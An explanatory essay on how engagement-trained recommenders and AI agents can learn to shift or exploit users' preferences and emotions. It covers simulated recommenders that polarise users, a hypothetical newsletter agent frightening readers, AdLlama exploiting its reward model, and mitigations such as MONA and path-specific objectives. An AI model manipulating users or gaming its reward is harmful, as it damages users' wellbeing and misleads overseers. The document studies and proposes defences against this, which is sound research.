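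Myopia sometimes failed even without this selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The agent rarely changed its move, so it credited its present cooperation with rewards that its past cooperation had produced.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service, in which users become more interested in whatever topic they see and use the service more if they like what it shows them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The effect appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above about 60 per cent, which suggests that a system has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit an incentive to change users' interests. The researchers chose how users' interests respond to what they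 see, so the experiment can't show how easily real tastes change. But it does show that changing the training procedure can increase the drift even when the measure of success stays the same.

Kasirzadeh and Evans looked for a strategy that seems more deliberate, which they call user tampering, where a recommender influences people's opinions to get more engagement later. A system can learn to tamper if it can influence users and its objective rewards doing so. It exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make, under the same training, in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. Researchers can simulate that world, but a company cannot observe it on a live platform.

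Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each of five users with different tastes, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. They also assumed, based on research into polarisation on social media, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans click more on articles from their own.

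With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their views. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly gave the centrist what he already liked, because opposing articles had no effect on him. The same pattern appeared with partisan users it had not encountered in training.

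Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. The alternative earned about as much reward, so polarising users was hardly necessary for high engagement. Yet the recommender learned to polarise users every time they retrained it. A company could not rely on its agent to choose a harmless strategy just because one was available.

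Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict, before a company deploys a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. Using a log of what people saw and what they chose, they trained a model to infer each user's changing preferences, then simulated how those preferences would develop under the new recommender.

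The method for judging whether a change is worrying is to estimate how much a user would have liked the same recommendations if his preferences had developed in a way the designers trust. Carroll and colleagues used two such standards, the user's initial preferences and the preferences he would have developed with a random feed. They then trained some recommenders to score highly on these standards as well as on engagement. The scores below come from simulated users.

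| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up with content that they would not have wanted at the start. The penalty prevented most of this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or almost 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this fall as slight, though few companies would agree. The improvement in the last two columns is less surprising than it looks, since the penalised recommenders had trained on exactly those measures.

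More worryingly, the model learned from the log overestimated the long-horizon recommender's total across the three scores, predicting 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. When the recommender had been trained against the learned model, the estimate was 7.17 and the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, so a company could have used it to decide which to avoid. But its errors were largest for the recommenders that shifted preferences most.

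### Which preferences should count?

Later work has cast doubt on whether any formula can separate good influence from bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, because he hates it. After that he is a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each further one. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Adding up reactions in this way is the objective that most closely matches that of a recommender trained on long-term engagement.

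The obvious remedy is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. The system then leaves him alone if he starts as a sceptic, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including these two, and find that each either encourages some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system can do nothing in many situations.

They also point out that the same numbers can describe a desirable change. Suppose the system recommends exercise classes, which Bob hates until he is fit and then loves. The system loses 100 points for the first class and gains 100 for each later one, but here most people would want it to persist. The mathematics can show that a system gains by changing Bob, but whether it should change him depends on a judgement about conspiracy theories and exercise.

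A control incentive is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for manipulation than for deciding what counts as manipulation. The newsletter agent has a control incentive over its readers' trust as well as their worry. A chatbot trained on its users' approval has one over their beliefs, since it may earn approval by changing them.

### Looking only at today

In the two-day example, an agent that counted only one day would choose the useful article. Shortening the horizon to a day works only if influencing the user takes longer than that to increase the reward. Someone who becomes anxious while talking to a chatbot may stay for another hour, so an agent that counts only today's minutes could still increase its reward by frightening him. To be safe, the horizon would have to be shorter than the time it takes for the user's state to affect the reward, and for a chatbot that could mean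 a single reply.

A short horizon also doesn't protect a reader who is already anxious. The one-day agent sends him the alarming article because it gets 16 minutes of engagement instead of 10. In the 2022 simulations by Carroll and colleagues, even the short-horizon recommender pushed users' preferences towards one spot, although less strongly than the long-horizon one. They added in a 2024 paper that shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

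This cure also depends on nobody later selecting among agents by their long-term results. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of its one-day agent. Small training errors lead some to overestimate how long readers will spend on alarming articles, so they send too many. At the end of the month, the company keeps the versions with the best retention (the share of subscribers still reading). If anxious readers keep coming back, the company will keep the versions that made the error. Each agent still optimises only for the current day, but the company has selected for the behaviour that the short horizon was supposed to prevent. Krueger and colleagues showed this happening in tiny problems with population-based training.

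Companies have good commercial reasons to select systems for their long-term effects on engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that rewards recommendations for later effects, such as deeper sessions and new uses of the site. The system improved retention-related measures in A/B tests, and Pinterest has deployed it in several parts of its service. People may well return because the recommendations are better. But a company that chooses systems this way cannot claim that a short training horizon removes the incentive to change users. The same applies to OpenAI's April 2025 version of ChatGPT, however it was trained, because OpenAI released it after a test in which more users returned daily.

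*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep the agent's short horizon while still taking long-term effects into account. The agent learns only from the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's opinion of where the action is likely to lead. An editor, for instance, could approve an article because she expects it to help readers next month. The agent never receives data on what readers actually do next month, so it cannot discover that frightening them keeps them coming back. This replaces the company's data with the editor's foresight and assumes that she can judge an article's long-term effects by reading it. The company would still have to avoid using monthly retention to choose between trained agents.

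### Ignoring what fear earns

Another approach lets the agent look ahead but gives it no credit for gains from changing the reader's state of mind. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) first ask designers to mark some things as delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what they should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. Political beliefs are a possible example. The agent then chooses its actions by the reward they would earn if the delicate things developed as they would under some default action.

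In the newsletter example, the delicate thing is the reader's mood, and the default is to send the useful article, which leaves him calm. The agent therefore scores its plans by the last column of the first table, which leaves out the 3 minutes that came from anxiety. Starting with the alarming article earns 18 and starting with the useful one earns 20, so the agent sends the useful one.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because it scores the short way as if the person were still standing there. But if he falls into the river by accident, it takes the short way.

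They think designers will often want an agent to adapt to accidents like this, but for the newsletter it is a serious weakness. A subscriber who is anxious about pending test results is like the person who has already fallen into the river. The agent did not frighten him, so it can send him alarming articles and count all 16 minutes.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried their method on the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. Users' tastes drifted less, with little loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. But tastes still drifted, so removing the agent's incentive to change people did not stop it from changing them. There was some drift even when the recommendations were random, because in this simulation people always become more interested in whatever they see.

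The method is therefore safe only if the delicate thing is stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to change it is unlikely to harm it by accident. Suppose the alarming article earned 11 minutes on the first day instead of 8. An agent with a path-specific objective would then send it every day because people read it for longer, and half the readers would become anxious as a side effect. A one-day agent would do the same. Neither approach works when the harmful article is also the one that people find most interesting at the time. A rule that only forbids the agent from aiming at anxiety fails in the same case.

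The calculation is also difficult. To leave out the reading time that fear added, the company needs to know how long its frightened readers would have read on Tuesday if they had seen Monday's article and stayed calm. It cannot simply use the readers who did stay calm as a comparison, because they may care less about their health and read less anyway. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments cannot in general measure such effects when they extend over more than one step. Designers can calculate them in a simulation, but only by making further assumptions about how users behave.

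Designers must also choose the default. They can use the behaviour of a policy they trust, a rule for how people's moods or tastes usually develop, or the assumption that nothing changes. Everitt and colleagues proposed a version of the last option, in which the system earns reward for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. A user who develops an interest in politics on his own would still see very little of it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

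What counts as delicate is an ethical decision, as Farquhar and colleagues say. In their simulation they marked users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. But tastes and loyalty can be hard to separate. In the newsletter example, a subscriber who opens every issue because he is worried about his headaches would look very loyal.

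### Penalising the change itself

A penalty on preference shifts can deal with side effects, because it applies whether or not the agent had anything to gain from the shift. If the alarming article earned 11 minutes on the first day, a large enough penalty for making readers anxious could still outweigh the gain. But the company must be able to detect the anxiety. The method that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022 infers preferences from choices, so it needs an assumption about how the two are related. In their simulation, the predictions held up fairly well when this assumption was somewhat wrong, but the researchers could check this only because they had created the users and knew their preferences.

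They also warn that the penalty will discourage some harmless changes. People's tastes develop in more ways than any list of trusted changes will include, and a recommender that introduces someone to jazz moves them away from both their initial preferences and those they would have formed with a random feed. A company that penalised every departure heavily would end up with a system optimised to keep people as they are.

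A penalty needs a baseline, since users would have changed somewhat anyway. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a user with how he would have developed if he had known about all the available content and chosen freely from it. Nobody can observe this, so they approximate it with a random feed. But a random feed is not neutral, because it depends on what is in the pool. If the newsletter picked at random between its two articles, half the readers would get the alarming one and a quarter would become anxious.

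Suppose the company penalised its agent only for anxiety above that level. The agent could send the alarming article to half its readers on the first day and leave exactly a quarter of all its readers anxious without being penalised. It would average 20.5 minutes over the two days, more than the 20 it would get by alarming nobody, and increasing the penalty would not change this. If the baseline were instead a newsletter that sent only useful articles, the agent would be penalised for every reader it made anxious, and a penalty of more than 2 minutes per anxious reader would stop it.

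We cannot tell from the data which of these baselines is right. In the published experiments, the researchers chose the baseline. In a company, the agent's designers would normally choose it, and their employer earns more if the baseline is lenient. Subscribers or an outside body could choose instead, but they would first need to know that the agent has a baseline and how many anxious readers it treats as normal.

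## How many small tests can find emotional triggers before users notice

The newsletter agent needed only one test to find that an alarming ending brought readers back, because the invented effect was large, with 17 per cent of readers returning instead of 11 per cent. Real differences between two versions of a message are usually much smaller, and a single test of ordinary size would miss most of them. An agent that runs thousands of tests can still find them by combining the results. Whether it finds them before its readers notice depends on how much data it has, how large the effects are, and what a reader would have to see to notice anything.

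### Thompson sampling

Bandit algorithms often use Thompson sampling to choose which variant to send next. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) trace the method to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials and list Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that have used it.

For each variant, the algorithm keeps two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. It adds 1 to α whenever the variant succeeds, for example by getting a click, and 1 to β whenever the variant fails. For each new recipient, it takes the following steps:

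1. It draws a plausible success rate for each variant at random from a beta distribution, a curve whose average is α / (α + β) and which narrows as results accumulate.
2. It sends the variant with the highest draw.
3. It records whether the message succeeded and updates that variant's α or β.

A heavily tested variant's draws are almost always close to its measured success rate. But a variant with few results can get a high draw by luck, so the algorithm keeps trying it until the evidence rules it out. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options.

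| Option | Times tried | Successes | Chance of being chosen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 600 | 82% |
| B | 1,000 | 400 | Almost 0% |
| C | 5 | 2 | 18% |

The last column is also the probability, given the results so far, that each option is the best of the three. Options B and C have both succeeded 40 per cent of the time. But after 1,000 trials B is almost certainly worse than A, whereas C has had only five trials and might be better. An algorithm that always chose the current leader would never test C enough to show whether it is. In simulations by Russo and colleagues, such an algorithm sometimes settled permanently on the worst of three options because that option had happened to succeed at first.

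Suppose the newsletter agent sends each ending of the headache article to 100 subscribers, and 11 return after the reassuring one and 17 after the alarming one. An analyst would not call this difference reliable, because chance would produce a gap that wide in more than one test out of five. Thompson sampling would still send the alarming ending to nearly nine in ten of the next readers. If each ending had gone to 300 people and the return rates had been the same, about 98 per cent of the next readers would get the alarming one.

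This gamble makes sense when the worst outcome is a lost click, but less so when the leading variant may frighten people, because most readers will receive that variant before anyone could show that it works.

### What a single test can detect

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a simple rule for how large a test needs to be:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of observations for each variant, and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The variance σ² measures how much individual results differ, and for a click rate p it equals p(1 − p). The rule assumes a significance level of 5 per cent, so two equally good variants will appear to differ in 5 per cent of tests. It also assumes a power of 80 per cent, so a test will detect a true difference of size δ four times out of five.

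Suppose one version of a post has a click rate of 2.0 per cent and another 2.4 per cent. The difference δ is 0.004, and the variance at the average rate of 2.2 per cent is about 0.0215, so the rule gives 16 × 0.0215 / 0.004² = 21,500 views per variant. A more exact formula gives about 21,000.

A service with a million views a day could therefore test 40 new variants against its current version every day. A person who sees 20 posts a day would need 2,100 days, or almost six years, to see just two variants 21,000 times each. Even if she kept a perfect record of her clicks, she could not find out in any reasonable time that one kind of post attracts her slightly more than another.

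However, a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent is a 20 per cent improvement, which is unusually large. Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of experiments, report that improvements are typically below 1 per cent and rarely above 2 or 3 per cent. Detecting a 1 per cent improvement on a click rate of 2 per cent would take about 7.8 million views per variant. The service with a million views a day would need more than two weeks to compare two variants.

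Many of the changes that Kohavi and colleagues discuss are to the colours and shapes of buttons, and rewriting a message can have a larger effect. But if most emotional effects are also small, even a large service could not find them by testing one message at a time.

### Combining thousands of headlines

The Upworthy archive shows how tests that are too small to reveal a pattern individually can reveal it together. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used the archive in *Negativity drives online news consumption* to study whether emotional words make people click. After filtering, they had 12,448 experiments comparing 53,699 headlines. Each experiment compared headlines for the same story, so a difference in clicks could not come from some stories being sadder than others.

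The average headline had about 3,800 views and a click rate of 1.4 per cent. A test of that size can reliably detect an improvement only if the click rate rises to roughly 2.2 per cent or more. In one experiment, four headlines for a story about marijuana had click rates ranging from 0.58 to 0.94 per cent, and luck could explain much of that gap.

Across all the experiments, however, Robertson and colleagues found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while each positive word lowered it by about 1 per cent. To detect a 2.3 per cent rise in a single test, Upworthy would have needed about 2.1 million views per headline, more than 500 times what it had. Combining the tests worked because negative words appeared in thousands of headlines, so chance differences between individual headlines largely averaged out.

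The results for particular emotions were less predictable. Before seeing the main data, the researchers registered a prediction that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would all increase clicks. Sad words did, but fearful words reduced clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people decide what to share in public than what to read in private.

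In the newsletter example, a fearful subject line might discourage people from opening an email, while a fearful last line encourages those who did open it to come back. The effect of an emotion therefore depends on which behaviour the company counts. An editor who watched only for fear and anger might also miss the words that were attracting clicks.

The possible fault in Upworthy's random assignment does not seem to explain the findings. Matias (2024) reports that Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

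A more serious limitation is that the archive records clicks rather than feelings. Robertson and colleagues caution that people who preferred negative headlines did not necessarily feel worse while reading them. Someone might click on a sad headline out of sympathy, or because it sounds more important. The experiments found words that increase clicks, but did not show that those words are emotional triggers.

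The researchers found this pattern by looking for it, using a dictionary that classifies words as positive or negative and choosing which emotions to study. A reward model trained on the same headlines could learn to score negative wording slightly higher without a dictionary or anyone asking whether emotion mattered. A text generator trained on that score would then use more negative wording.

### False winners and fading effects

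A company that runs many tests will also get many false positives. Suppose all 40 of the day's new variants are as good as the current version. At the 5 per cent significance level, about two will still appear to differ from it, typically one for the better and one for the worse. If the company tests only for improvements, about two will appear to be better. According to Kohavi and colleagues, Microsoft now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year. If none of the changes had any effect, about 5,000 tests would still appear to show one.

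Small tests can also greatly exaggerate effects. In a 2023 study, changing square design elements to rounded ones appeared to increase clicks by 55 per cent, but the test had only 919 visits. When Kohavi and colleagues repeated it on three websites, each with at least 1.9 million users, the estimated increases were 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, and none was statistically significant. An agent that had run the original test would have learned a rule that has almost no effect on clicks.

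A useless rule about corners does no harm, but an agent could just as easily adopt alarming endings after a lucky result and frighten readers without gaining any visits.

Testing each apparent winner again removes most of the false ones. If, on average, one useless variant a day passes the first test, a second test at the same standard will wrongly confirm about one every 40 days. A service with a million views a day has more than enough traffic to run these second tests. A small newsletter may not have enough readers, so it is more likely to go on believing false results.

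Correct findings can also go out of date. The basic form of Thompson sampling assumes that each variant's success rate stays the same, but a variant can become less effective as people get used to it. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later headlines attracted fewer clicks than its earlier ones, and they suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new.

Suppose 2.4 per cent of the first 10,000 recipients click on an alarming subject line, but readers then tire of it and the rate drops to 1.6 per cent. The rate for a second subject line stays at 2.0 per cent. Because the algorithm averages over the whole history, the alarming line will look at least as good as the second until another 10,000 people have received it. Designers can shorten this delay by giving recent results more weight.

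Emotional triggers fade as readers get used to them, but this protects readers only if the agent cannot replace the ones that stop working. An algorithm that chooses from a fixed pool will eventually run out of effective scares, but an agent that writes its own text can keep producing new ones. Limiting how many variants such an agent may test would therefore slow it down more than readers' boredom would.

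### Learning about one person

An agent that must learn everything about a reader from her own clicks will learn slowly. Personalised systems avoid this by learning from many people at once. The contextual form of Thompson sampling, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, replaces the separate success rate for each variant with a model that predicts how a person with certain features will respond. It chooses variant a with probability

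p(a) = Pr(a is the best variant for features s, given history h).

The features s describe the reader, and the history h contains the results for all readers. To choose a variant, the algorithm draws one plausible version of the model, uses it to predict this reader's response to each variant, and sends the one with the highest prediction. Her response then updates the model, which changes the algorithm's predictions for other readers with similar features.

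A thousand similar people who each see 20 posts a day generate 20,000 views a day, so they reach the 21,000 that one variant needs in just over a day. If a new subscriber opens two articles about heart symptoms in her first week, the agent can treat her like the thousands of earlier subscribers who did the same. It may send her an alarming ending because such endings worked on them, even though it has never tried one on her.

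The agent has learned the average response of people like her, which may differ from her own. Suppose alarming posts raise a group's click rate from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent. Everyone in the group may be slightly more likely to click, or the rate may have risen to 2.8 per cent for half of them and stayed the same for the rest. In the second case, an agent that uses only the group average will send alarming posts to many people who are no more likely to click on them but may still find them upsetting. More detailed features could separate the two halves, but the agent would have less data on each smaller group.

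One person's data are usually too sparse, but a chatbot can be an important exception. Clicks are rare and the effect in the example is small, whereas a chatbot gets a response to nearly everything it writes, and some of its effects may be large. Suppose a user replies to half of the chatbot's ordinary messages but to 70 per cent of those that suggest the chatbot is lonely. The sample-size calculation gives only about 90 messages of each type. At 30 messages a day, the chatbot would have enough data in six days without using other users' data. It might need even less time, since the user may tell it what makes him feel guilty.

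A personalised system can also act before it has reliable evidence. As in the headache example, Thompson sampling would start to favour the lonely messages after a few promising replies. Some of those guesses would be wrong, but the user would still receive the messages.

### AdLlama

Meta's advert-writing model, AdLlama, shows how much a company can gain from combining very weak signals. It was trained using a reward model that predicted clicks. The reward model had learned from about 7 million pairs of adverts, each with at least 2,000 views per advert. Even so, Jiang and colleagues report that it picked the better advert in new pairs only about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

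That was enough to raise the click rate by 6.7 per cent in Meta's trial, a ten-week A/B test in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. The estimate is not very precise, since the data are compatible with a true increase from under 1 to about 13 per cent.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their adverts, about 20 each instead of 17. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions. The extra versions also gave Meta's delivery system, which favours the best-performing ones, more to choose from.

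The trial measured only clicks, views, and the number of adverts and versions that advertisers created. It therefore provides good evidence that training on past clicks leads to more clicks, but no evidence about how the adverts achieved this or how they affected the people who saw them.

The engineers did find one undesirable effect. When they trained the model for too long, its predicted score kept rising but its text became irrelevant or repetitive, because it had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. They monitored training with another reward model, asked people to compare a small number of texts, and chose a version from before the quality declined. Such checks can catch an advert that no longer makes sense, but are less likely to catch one that makes readers feel inadequate, because it may be well written.

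### An agent that rewrites its own rules

The guide-writing agent described by Hernandez and colleagues has far less data than Meta. It published 26 guides in five months, and its first analysis covered 16 social media posts. Posts with a contrarian opening had an average engagement score of 817, 1.83 times the overall average, so the agent made this style its default.

In the next analysis, of 20 posts, contrarian openings were still the most successful, but their average score had fallen to 387.5, only 1.29 times the overall average, which had also fallen by a third. Hernandez and colleagues cannot tell whether the overall average fell because the platform showed the posts to fewer people, because the audience grew tired, or because of the choice of topics.

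The agent also withdrew its rule favouring openings that told a story about the author, after these did worst in the second analysis. Only four posts in that analysis had opened with the author's own activities. The agent recorded the withdrawal so that later runs could not return to the style.

The system can abandon a rule when the evidence changes, which is a strength. But its comparisons between posts are much weaker than an A/B test, because the posts covered different topics and appeared on different days. A single success could also distort them. The agent's most popular post scored 5,670, more than 12 times the average in the first analysis. With so few posts, the agent may adopt a binding rule or a permanent ban based on one post that did well or badly by chance.

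The operator chooses the topics, reviews every guide and can correct such mistakes by overruling anything in the strategy file, where the agent keeps its rules. The operator estimates that the whole job takes about an hour and a half a week for three guides. With so little to review, the operator could easily notice a rule to upset people. Nobody could review the 640,000 advert versions in Meta's trial as closely.

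The results do not show that the agent found an emotional trigger. A contrarian opening may provoke readers, but it may also lead them to expect something they have not heard before.

### Agents that ignore their audience

An agent may see how its audience responds and still not adapt to it. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined whether agents write more of what earns them votes. They studied Moltbook, a social network where about 2.6 million AI agents post, comment and vote, with no human participants.

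They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and identified the three most popular and three least popular posts in each group. They then used a language model to represent the meaning of every post as a list of numbers, which allowed them to measure how similar two sets of posts were. An agent that was learning from votes should write its next ten posts closer in meaning to its popular posts and further from its unpopular ones. The measure was

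net progress = change in distance from unpopular posts − change in distance from popular posts.

The average was about zero, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers randomly shuffled the votes to remove any connection with the posts. The agents did not adopt the wording of their popular posts, and commenting on another agent's post did not make an agent's later posts more like it.

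This should somewhat reassure anyone who fears that every AI agent with an audience will drift towards whatever excites that audience. The Moltbook agents received plenty of feedback, but most of them apparently had no effective way of using it to change their posts. The guide-writing agent did, because its designers required it to read its strategy file before choosing a topic or writing. An operator who wanted a Moltbook agent to seek votes could probably add a similar file in an afternoon.

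The study could also have missed some adaptation. It compared the general meaning and wording of whole groups of posts, so it would barely have detected an agent that kept its topics and style but learned to end on a worrying question. A few agents could also have adapted strongly without changing the overall pattern. Because the voters were other AI agents, the votes are weak evidence of what would have worked on people.

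### What a person could notice

The best-known experiment on emotion in a social media feed found effects that nobody could have noticed in themselves. For *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered the Facebook feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. The feed randomly left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words for one group of users, and some that contained negative words for another. Control groups lost a similar share of posts regardless of emotional content.

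People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. Both main effects had a standardised size of 0.02, meaning the average difference between the groups was a fiftieth of the typical variation between people. By Kohavi and colleagues' rule, a test needs about 40,000 people per group to detect an effect of that size reliably, and Facebook had about 155,000.

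Removing emotional posts also made people write less. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer. An agent that counted writing as engagement would therefore have scored higher by keeping emotional posts in the feed, especially positive ones, even with no information about anyone's mood. At Upworthy, where the metric was clicks, positive words reduced engagement.

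The paper claims that emotions spread between people "without their awareness", but its evidence is word counts. These cannot show what people noticed and are a poor guide to what they felt, which is why later audits of social media feeds have asked users directly. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. Facebook's users had agreed to its general data policy, but that would not have told them that their feed was part of an experiment that week.

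None of these experiments directly shows how often people notice that a system is adapting to them, because the researchers measured clicks, comments and words and did not ask the audience what it had noticed. The main reason to think that people usually fail to notice is that each of them can see very little.

After a month, a subscriber may notice that most issues of the newsletter end with a teaser. But she never sees the versions that lost in testing, and she can't learn much from her own behaviour either. AdLlama added about two clicks per thousand views, so someone who saw 20 such adverts a day would click on about one more every 25 days.

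Subscribers could learn more by comparing their emails. Two friends who received different endings to the same article would know that the company was testing something. But if the agent personalised everything, they might assume that the differences reflected their interests. The company has everyone's results in one log, while the friends would still not know which ending had won, or why.

Testing whether readers notice would not be difficult. A company could send volunteers two newsletters for a month, only one of which adapted to its readers, and then ask them which one did. If 60 per cent could identify it correctly, about 200 volunteers would probably be enough to show that they were not just guessing. The health newsletter could run this test with 2 per cent of its subscribers.

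## What deployed feeds and companion apps show

A subscriber may notice that she spends longer on a newsletter than she meant to, even if she never notices that it is adapting to her. Social media users often regret the time they spend on it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier. They argue that the problem would remain even if a company cared only about its users' happiness and not about profit, because it would still be guessing what they want from what they do.

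### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If it does not appeal, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for the time the impulsive self is likely to waste. In the model, only the reflective self's judgement counts as what the user really wants.

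Each item has a chance p of appealing to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness, and compare it to the pull of potato chips that a guest at a party keeps eating when he would rather stop. After each item, there is also a chance q that the reflective self still wants more. Write v for the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more, and W for what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere. On average,

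session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items that the reflective self wanted. The second covers the items that the user then watches on impulse, which are worth nothing to the reflective self and each reduce the net value by W. If the net value would be negative, the user does not open the app.

Suppose an app shows one-minute videos. The user's reflective self wants ten of them on average (q = 0.9) and values each at 1.3 points, while a minute spent elsewhere is worth 1 point.

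| Videos on offer | p | Videos per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 11 | 2 |
| More moreish | 2/3 | 12 | 1 |
| More moreish | 3/4 | 13 | 0 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| More interesting, so the reflective self wants 12 | 0 | 12 | 3.6 |

The company can lengthen the average session from 10 videos to 12 by making the videos more moreish or more interesting. The user's net gain falls to 1 point in the first case and rises to 3.6 in the second, but a company that measures only session length sees the same improvement in both cases.

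The main result is that if the company can change only moreishness, maximising engagement leaves users with no net value from their sessions, which in this example are 13 videos long. Every increase in moreishness looks like a success up to that point, but any further increase makes the user give up the app altogether.

A moreish video may also be a good one. If the value of each video rose with moreishness, from 1.3 points at p = 0 towards 1.7 at p = 1, the user would do best at p = 0.5, with sessions of 11 videos and a net gain of 4 points. But a company that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.87, where sessions last more than 16 videos and the user's net gain is again zero.

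The user's tastes and mood stay fixed in this model. The video app gains by finding content that its users already struggle to stop watching, whereas the two-day newsletter agent gained by making calm readers anxious. This problem could therefore remain even if engineers removed every incentive to change users.

In the model, return visits are better evidence than minutes spent, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. But a user who gains 1 point per session returns as reliably as one who gains 3.6, and real people also open apps out of habit.

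The model is theoretical, so it shows that an optimiser could find moreish content without anyone intending it, but not that one has. Researchers have to ask users of a real platform to find out whether their engagement and judgement diverge.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated both sets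 of tweets, mixed in random order.

The comparison with a chronological feed matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets in either feed, so we could learn little about the algorithm from the anger alone. The table shows the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, where 1 equals the typical variation within the chronological feed.

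| Rating by participants | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

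The ranked feed made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed Twitter would keep whatever brought people back.

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets the algorithm selected less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. The two-selves model predicts this sort of gap between time spent and stated preference, although the audit did not measure how long users spent on the political tweets they disliked.

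The Twitter audit comes closest of the studies of live platforms to showing an optimiser finding a tactic. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and it picked angrier tweets than users' choice of accounts can explain. But it may have picked them for something that often accompanies anger, such as a connection with the day's news. The audit also cannot separate what the algorithm learned from engineers' choices about which kinds of engagement to predict.

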